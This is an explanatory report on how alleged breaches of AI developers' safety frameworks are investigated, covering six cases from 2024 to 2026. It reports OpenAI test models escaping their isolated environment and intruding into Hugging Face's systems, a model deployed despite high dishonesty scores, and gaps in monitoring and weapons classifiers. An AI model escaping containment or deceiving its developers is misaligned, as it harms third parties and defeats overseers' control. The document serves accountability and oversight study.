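# Who investigates when an AI developer is accused of breaking its own safety policy

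## Safety frameworks and what counts as breaking one

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its advanced models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. These risks include help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most such risk management is still voluntary, as the second International AI Safety Report noted (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

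When a company is accused of breaking its safety framework, someone has to establish what happened, decide whether it was a breach, and impose a consequence if it was. The company could do this itself, or an outside investigator, a professional body, a regulator or a court could do it. How well any of them could do it depends a good deal on what the frameworks require companies to do, which is often less than it first appears.

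### What a framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, which usually follow the same pattern. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new precautions, and promises to run evaluations, which test whether a model has reached it. If a model has, the company must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. These protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and limit what users can get the model to do. Nine of the twelve frameworks also contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

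A typical clause, in version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), sets a threshold called High for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI promises not to deploy High models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis of how harm could occur. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board may reverse those decisions.

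Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 turned a habit of a few companies into an industry practice. There, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, a company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Companies could change their approach later but had to explain why publicly.

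Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Seoul text contains no penalty and designates no one to receive complaints about such failures.

### Five kinds of breach

A breach here means an act or omission that violates the requirements of the framework in force at the time. There are five kinds of alleged breach, and they require quite different evidence. The examples in the table draw on OpenAI's clause and on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

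| Kind of breach | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed procedure or deadline | Anthropic promises a Risk Report, a public assessment of its models' dangers, every three to six months, and publishes none for eight | Dates and documents, many of them public |
| Missing safeguard | OpenAI releases a High model without the protections its clause requires | Access to systems, security records and staff |
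| Crossed threshold | A model reaches High and the company goes on treating it as if it had not | Test results, and experts to interpret them |
| False statement about compliance | A Risk Report describes a safeguard that nobody has switched on | The statement, set against internal records |
| Rule rewritten to avoid a breach | A company loosens a requirement just before a release that would have violated it | Both texts, their dates, and records of why the company made the change |

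Missed deadlines are the easiest violations to prove but usually the least useful for judging danger. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Thresholds need more care, because a model that becomes dangerous has not broken any promise. The breach lies in what the company does next, or in its failure to run the test that would have told it. (The Seoul text uses "breached" for the crossing itself, which invites confusion.)

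It is harder to say whether a company has broken its safety framework if it changed the rule first. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, so a company that relaxes a requirement just before releasing a model that would have violated it may, on a strict reading, have committed no breach. The company may still have broken a related promise, such as the Seoul undertaking to explain changes publicly, and anyone who relied on the old rule has reason to feel cheated. A fair test of any route for investigating complaints is whether it can deal with such cases.

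### Why many allegations are hard to decide

Suppose an employee alleges that OpenAI released a High model with inadequate safeguards. OpenAI replies that it had safeguards, that its leaders judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", and that the framework leaves that judgement to them. An investigator could find out whether the leaders looked at the evidence. But the clause does not define "sufficiently", so the investigator would have no standard for deciding that their judgement was wrong and that the error was a breach.

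Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework got 34% and the median was 18%. The scores measure written promises, which an adjudicator has to apply even though a company's practice may be better or worse. None of the twelve companies reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could check. Most promises to pause are qualified by phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

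Some clauses also apply only if the company decides that they do. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. But a model counts as highly capable only "if we conclude that" it has crossed a particular threshold, so Anthropic has no such duty unless it reaches that conclusion. Meta tied its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so an investigator would also need to know what other developers' models can do.

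Companies have a serious argument for this looseness. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its biological threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Strict rules can also backfire. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, relays Anthropic's point that its older policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

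That last point seems at least as relevant to who judges as to how the rule is worded. A company that bears the consequences of the answer has a reason to avoid looking closely. An outside judge would not have that reason, but would have to rely on the same inconclusive tests.

Precise criteria are not enough on their own, either. Until June 2026, the deployment criteria of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone with the test results could apply this criterion, but a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. Zhu (2026) records in *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change over time, that xAI then replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no account of the change.

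### Which text was in force

Anyone judging an allegation must first establish which text of the policy was in force at the time. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a decision taken in late April might fall under version 3.1 or 3.2 depending on the date. A version number does not always identify a single text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with altered text under the same label or at the same address. Most of the alterations were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta changed the scope of its framework and the trigger for withholding a model without changing the version number, so two people could have held different rules under the same number. Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive to assemble the texts, and could not retrieve three known versions.

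Zhu then asked how much of the change a reader would learn about from the companies themselves. The study breaks each framework into single commitments and traces 710 of them across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it will disclose, or what consequence follows. Zhu compared every material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was "announced" if the account conveyed it and its direction, "partially announced" if the account named only the commitment or its general class, and "silent" if the account did not identify it even that far. With *M* for all material changes, *P* for the partially announced and *S* for the silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

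> strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
>
> lenient rate = *S* / *M*

xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, which leaves eight pairs and 392 material changes. Of these 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate 118/392, or 30%. Zhu also looked at direction across all twelve pairs. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, which is 75%.

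The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Every commitment also has equal weight, whether it is a promise to pause or a detail of review timing.

The lenient rate is the least reliable figure. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases alone. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the checks on it, and Claude's developer is one of the companies under study. No second human coded anything independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. So the finding that companies leave most changes without a clear announcement seems fairly reliable, but how many they leave out altogether depends on how one counts partial announcements. Zhu also finds that companies are quieter about weakenings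 than strengthenings, though Zhu infers nothing about motive. That finding also depends on the measure, since the rates for weakenings and strengthenings are 70% and 52% on the strict measure but 33% and 30% on the lenient one.

An investigator can't rely on a company's changelog to learn what its rule used to be, and needs to compare the old and new texts directly.

### Anthropic's two documents

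Whether a developer has broken its policy can depend on which version applies, as Anthropic's promise to pause shows. In its 2023 policy, the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In October 2024 it replaced that commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", a change that Zhu could not find in the company's account of the revision. A narrower promise to pause training remained until February 2026, when Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 and argued at length that if one company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

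Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, partly because a footnote had made the old commitment weaker than it looked. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was pulling ahead without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not have kept. Their preference for candour is reasonable, but the change leaves fewer firm promises for anyone to enforce. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The policy's most demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals that are not "hard commitments", so missing one does not breach the policy.

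Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued in December 2025 to meet its statutory duties. Anthropic calls the scaling policy voluntary, so a breach of it goes first to the company's own reporting channel and board, and exposes the company to public criticism. The breach could also matter under consumer-protection rules against misleading statements if the company has misdescribed what it does. The Frontier Compliance Framework is the document Anthropic offers to regulators, and in California a developer that violates its own published framework risks fines of up to $1 million per violation.

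The voluntary policy and the compliance document are not cleanly separated. Anthropic accepts that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", and it has revised thresholds in the compliance document to match changes in the policy. Version 2.2 of the policy also contained plans for security audits, with sampling of controls and testing by outside experts of proven standing. Zhu traces these plans to the compliance document, where much of the detail is gone and what remains is a general statement that Anthropic regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. A complainant cannot check the compliance document's earlier wording on Anthropic's portal, because the company had withdrawn the three previous versions by the time Zhu collected the files.

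### What to ask of each route

Internal review, whistleblowing, outside investigators, professional discipline, regulators and courts differ in too many ways for a single ranking to mean much. The same questions apply to all of them, though:

- Who may bring a complaint: staff only, or also users, rivals and the public?
- Who finds the facts, and who pays them?
- What evidence can they compel, and what must they ask for politely?
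- Who decides whether there was a breach?
- How sure must the decision-maker be?
- What sanction can follow, and against whom, the company or a person?
- Who hears an appeal?

The standard of proof is how sure an investigator must be to find a breach. The lowest of the common standards, preponderance of the evidence, requires only that a breach be more likely than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a much stricter standard, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The choice of standard hardly matters for a missed deadline, but it may decide a case about whether a model crossed a threshold. If a panel of experts thought it 60% likely that a model had passed Anthropic's biological threshold, a complaint would succeed under the preponderance standard and fail under the other two.

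The wording of the clause can shift the burden of proof just as far. If a company must add safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule a capability out, the complainant only has to show that doubt existed. If the duty begins only once the model has the capability, the complainant has to prove the capability, using tests that developers find inconclusive. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches a threshold, which would put the burden on the company, but it says it cannot commit to following that recommendation unilaterally and unconditionally.

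## The alleged breaches so far and who judged them

At least six times since 2024, a developer has been publicly accused of breaking its safety framework or has disclosed a lapse that raised the question of whether it had. No outside body appears to have ruled publicly on any of these six cases. In most of them, the company itself interpreted the clause, established the facts and announced the conclusion.

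Two watchdog groups made several of the accusations. The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded, keeps a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs, tracks the safety practices of the leading developers. Neither group can force a company to disclose information. They compare a company's safety policy with what it publishes when it releases a model, usually a system card or model card (a report on the model's tests and safeguards), and ask the company about any gap. They are therefore good at catching breaches that are largely evident from a company's own publications, but they tend to miss others.

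### Late tests at Anthropic and a dishonesty limit at xAI

Anthropic admitted the earliest of the six alleged breaches in 2024, when it reported that it had completed some evaluations a few days late and that in others it might not have got the best performance out of its models. The delay is little evidence of danger. The second problem, which evaluators call weak elicitation, matters more because it can lead a company to conclude that a model is below a threshold it has crossed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats even a careful one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic itself found these problems, judged them and published its conclusions.

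xAI's case ought to have been easy, because the clause contained a number. The company had missed its Seoul deadline for a framework: it published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version only in August. This account comes from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that sets out the Midas Project's findings. Under the August version, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, the dishonesty benchmark. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9%.

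AI Lab Watch noticed the violation. The Information, a technology news site, reported it the week California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Stein-Perlman accused xAI of violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI answered that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. The rule, as Gallagher states it, has no exception for coding models, and the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do.

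This looks like the clearest breach of the six, and there is no sign that it had any consequences. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. Zhu found that xAI has since removed from its framework the numerical limit that Grok Code Fast 1 appears to have broken.

### Google's Deep Think update

The accusation against Google depends on whether it evaluated an updated model, which only Google knows. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons longer about a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The comparison is a little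 unfair because the lower score is for the ordinary model, not the previous Deep Think. Still, it would be hard to argue that an update with such a score needed no new evaluations.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations", which supported the launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and gave it a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

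The inference is plausible, but even if it is right, it does not prove a breach. As Gallagher reports the clause, Google promised to run evaluations but made no mention of publishing them. If Google ran its additional tests before 12 February, it may have kept the promise without saying so. An investigator with access to the test logs and the name of the underlying model could settle this quickly, but the Midas Project could only send more questions.

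### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and announced that this was the first model it would treat as High in cybersecurity. High means, roughly, that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI was not certain the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out.

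The label matters because a table in the Preparedness Framework sets out safeguards for each capability threshold. Those for High cyber capability include protection against misuse before external deployment and, for "large-scale internal deployment", "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model works against what its developers intended, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. This second clause covers OpenAI's own use of the model, although the dispute began with a product launch.

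The Midas Project accused OpenAI of going ahead without the misalignment safeguards. The group also alleged a violation of state law, because SB 53 had come into force the month before, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had already given its defence in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

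Both readings have some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table column that describes the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model able to get around its technical controls could, if it also had long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The next column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which can be read to mean that each safeguard applies only where its particular risk exists. A model without long-range autonomy would then not pose this risk or need the safeguard. The Midas Project's simpler reading is that the safeguard has only one condition, large-scale internal deployment, because that is the only one in the safeguards column and OpenAI could have added a second if it had wanted one.

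Another part of the framework seems to favour the Midas Project. Among the arguments OpenAI lists that it might use to show it is protected against a misaligned model is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore a way of *meeting* the requirement, and OpenAI would have to make that case in a Safeguards Report and submit it to its Safety Advisory Group. A separate table, on long-range autonomy, also seems to help, since it calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category, but OpenAI could reply that the row only concerns models that already have long-range autonomy.

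The precautions OpenAI described would probably not have satisfied the stricter reading of the clause. The company monitored its staff's use of the model asynchronously, so it could detect trouble but not stop it as it happened. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Gallagher objects that the introduction to the same document says the launch was "activating the associated safeguards". This could matter legally because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, although the document does include the qualification on page 29.

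Outside commentators mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. All three criticize the industry's safety record, and none could hear both sides.

An earlier reading is perhaps better evidence, because its author was not trying to win a dispute. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarizes the new text as saying that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. A specialist had therefore read the clause much as the Midas Project later did, but was not quite sure. The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument, but calling the clause "not ambiguous" goes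 too far.

If OpenAI is right about the wording, the question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous task completion.

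The system card has evidence for both sides here too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges.

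OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it treated the model as having it. It also could not properly measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it treated the model as lacking the capability. The proxies may have justified the difference, but the second assumption also spared the company a demanding set of safeguards. Anthropic's older policy created the same temptation. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, has written of "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Outsiders cannot check from a system card whether OpenAI did.

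The timing is also awkward for OpenAI. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI instead left the framework unchanged and put its interpretation in the report that accompanied the model, which comes close to rewriting the rule to avoid a breach.

The framework makes OpenAI responsible for handling these allegations, and the company promises to "track and appropriately investigate" any potential noncompliance that employees report or that otherwise comes to light. An OpenAI spokesperson said publicly that the model had completed its "full testing and governance process". The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, *California AG Sues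 OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026), but the suit centres on an event in July.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI connected the incident to its models, according to the public broadcaster KQED. In its technical report, OpenAI states that it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July. Its staff had investigated alerts from the test environment on 27 June and 5 July, and testing had resumed on 7 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other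 Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In either account, the incident undermined OpenAI's assurances that it tested dangerous models in secure isolation and monitored them closely.

It also led to a new accusation. The Preparedness Framework has a level above High, called Critical, at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified matching safeguards and security standards. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and execute a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Calvin and Johnston both told Nolan that the July models appeared to meet this definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company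 has …*).

Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because the flaws in the July incident may not have been of the most severe type. That doubt affects only the first route. The second does not mention severity, and a dispute over it would depend on whether Hugging Face counted as well defended and whether the attack was novel.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It promised a thorough review with external advisers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assessed the models' behaviour. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It cited the incident and, separately, preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold.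 It did not say whether the models that had attacked Hugging Face met that threshold, but it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

It is unclear whether this amounted to the promised halt. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls, while a significant amount of other work remained on hold. But the promise applies only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, so the company can arguably fulfill it by writing the standards down. OpenAI could also argue that the duty never arose, since it determined only that Astra *may* be Critical.

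The incident revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that a model that had worked independently over a weekend plainly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI was now required to have the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. The argument is strong for the July models, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability.

### Anthropic's missing weapons filters

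Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations with its models and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. In a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, it disclosed that these classifiers had not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access.

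The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual review systems had no records to check. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out the kind of people it was worried about.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people sent in the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends heavily on the model's ability to spot the dangerous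 conversations among 133 million exchanges. Anthropic was less reassuring about its own processes, writing that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz's review of the disclosure, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), records Anthropic calling the gap a breach of its policy. The gap opened under the policy that preceded version 3.0 and closed after version 3.0 took effect, so to decide whether it was a breach, an investigator would have to check whether each version required the classifiers to cover contractors or only customers. Anthropic had also told the public in its own first Risk Report, in February 2026, that the risk was very low, without considering the feedback platforms. It has since changed that rating to low. Neither account suggests that Anthropic knew of the gap in February.

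Anthropic judged this case from start to finish. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the Risk Reports but has not done so. Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and used it to check whether part of the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, described that part as candid and largely faithful. It also criticized the redaction of an entire incident that was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published the report anyway.

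Anthropic had meanwhile changed one of its weapons thresholds. The old one covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers to develop novel weapons, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic states that its models may provide significant uplift to such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, a complainant would have had at least an arguable case that the models had crossed the threshold.

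Thezvi no longer takes safety policies literally. He expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it is below the threshold. He would still prefer companies to honour the thresholds as written, "because that is what commitments are for". His opinion of Anthropic nevertheless improved slightly because it disclosed so much that it could have kept to itself. He acknowledges that this judgement presumes the company has not left out the worst.

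### How the cases came to light

Only the Hugging Face intrusion became known through someone with independent evidence. In the other cases, the evidence came largely from the companies' own publications or statements.

| Case | How it came to light | Company's position | Independent ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: late tests and weak elicitation, 2024 | Anthropic reported it | Admitted falling short | None |
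| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, from xAI's own documents | The limit did not apply to a coding model | None |
| Google: Deep Think, February 2026 | The Midas Project, from Google's releases and its replies to questions | Existing tests applied, and additional ones confirmed safety | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The Midas Project; OpenAI's system card contained the disputed reading | The wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were not necessary | None; California would not say whether it was investigating |
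| OpenAI: Critical threshold, July 2026 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; outside experts applied the clause | No answer on whether the models were Critical | None; California has sued over the incident |
| Anthropic: classifiers off, May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it | Admitted the gap and revised its February risk rating | None; the Long-Term Benefit Trust has not requested a review |

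## Investigation inside the company

A developer accused of breaking its safety framework is usually the first to investigate, and often the only one. The company has the logs, the test results and the staff who understand them. It also has a lot to lose from an adverse finding, so it matters who handles the complaint and whether that person took part in the decision at issue.

### One report at Anthropic

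An engineer at Anthropic might notice that the company's weapons classifiers are not running on some of its traffic, as happened until April 2026, but be unsure whether this violates the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has a separate noncompliance policy for such cases and gave its staff a new version in February 2026. Anthropic says this version lets employees first ask informally about a possible violation.

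The engineer can then file a formal report, either signed or anonymous. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that Anthropic uses NAVEX, an outside hotline service, for anonymous reports. Reports usually go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the company to offer at least one other recipient, an executive who does not report to that officer.

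The company must then investigate "promptly", correct the problem if it substantiates the report, and document what it found. Every quarter it updates the board on all such reports, including those it rejected. If a substantiated report involves "a material safety risk", the company must promptly notify the board and may also notify the public.

The duty to tell the board about rejected reports gives directors a chance to notice a complaint that management dismissed too easily. But three months is a long time in this industry. Google released its next model only a week after its disputed Deep Think update.

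The rules leave several important matters open:

- "Promptly" is the only deadline.
- The policy does not define "substantiated", so it sets no standard of proof.
- It gives the engineer no right of appeal.
- The company itself decides whether a risk is material, and therefore whether the board hears at once or at the end of the quarter.

According to AIWI, employees and board members can report under the noncompliance policy, and research partners and outside evaluators apparently can too, but customers and the public cannot. The policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Other misconduct falls under separate policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote its summary.

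### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models under it, decides what its wording means, and receives reports that someone has broken it. A court system would separate these jobs. The officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether each Risk Report is adequate. A complaint that Anthropic should not have released a model will therefore often concern a decision the officer approved. AIWI names Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as the officer.

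Anthropic has a rule for this conflict. In the version that AIWI summarizes, a report about the officer's behaviour went directly to Anthropic's president. The scaling policy now requires that at least one recipient be a board member. The company could meet this requirement by still sending the report to the president, Daniela Amodei, because she also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing. She is also the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

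It is also unclear which reports the rule covers. It applies to those that concern "the conduct of the RSO", but an engineer who objects to a release the officer approved may not be accusing the officer of anything. If the rule is read narrowly, the officer could investigate that complaint.

Anthropic's review of its own compliance in 2024 was honest, but it also shows the weakness of investigating internally. Besides the late tests and the weak elicitation, Anthropic reported two more shortfalls. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. In one area, it had also not designed its tests to confirm the safety margin the policy required.

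Few outsiders could have discovered most of this, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But Anthropic also concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it dealt with three of them partly by changing or clarifying the policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so a three-day delay would no longer have been a breach. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change, because it believed the extra days had produced better tests. An outside judge might have accepted that argument as mitigation but could not have changed the policy.

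### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over releases. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a release until they have addressed its concerns. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2024 OpenAI named four members: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to human existence.

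The committee has used this power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On other occasions, he said, its requests for more information had delayed a model, and management had not resisted. The September 2026 update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, reports this testimony. The coalition counts it in OpenAI's favour, but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee was enforcing the Preparedness Framework or raising some other concern.

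It is also unclear how much the committee sees. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for overseeing the company. They may therefore depend on briefings from the executives whose decisions they are checking. The coalition could not establish whether, before the attack on Hugging Face, anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra that August, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. There appears to be no public record of whether the committee asked for the pause.

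The committee's independence is limited too. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised two state attorneys general that it would have a second such director by late October, but had not yet named one. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

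### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

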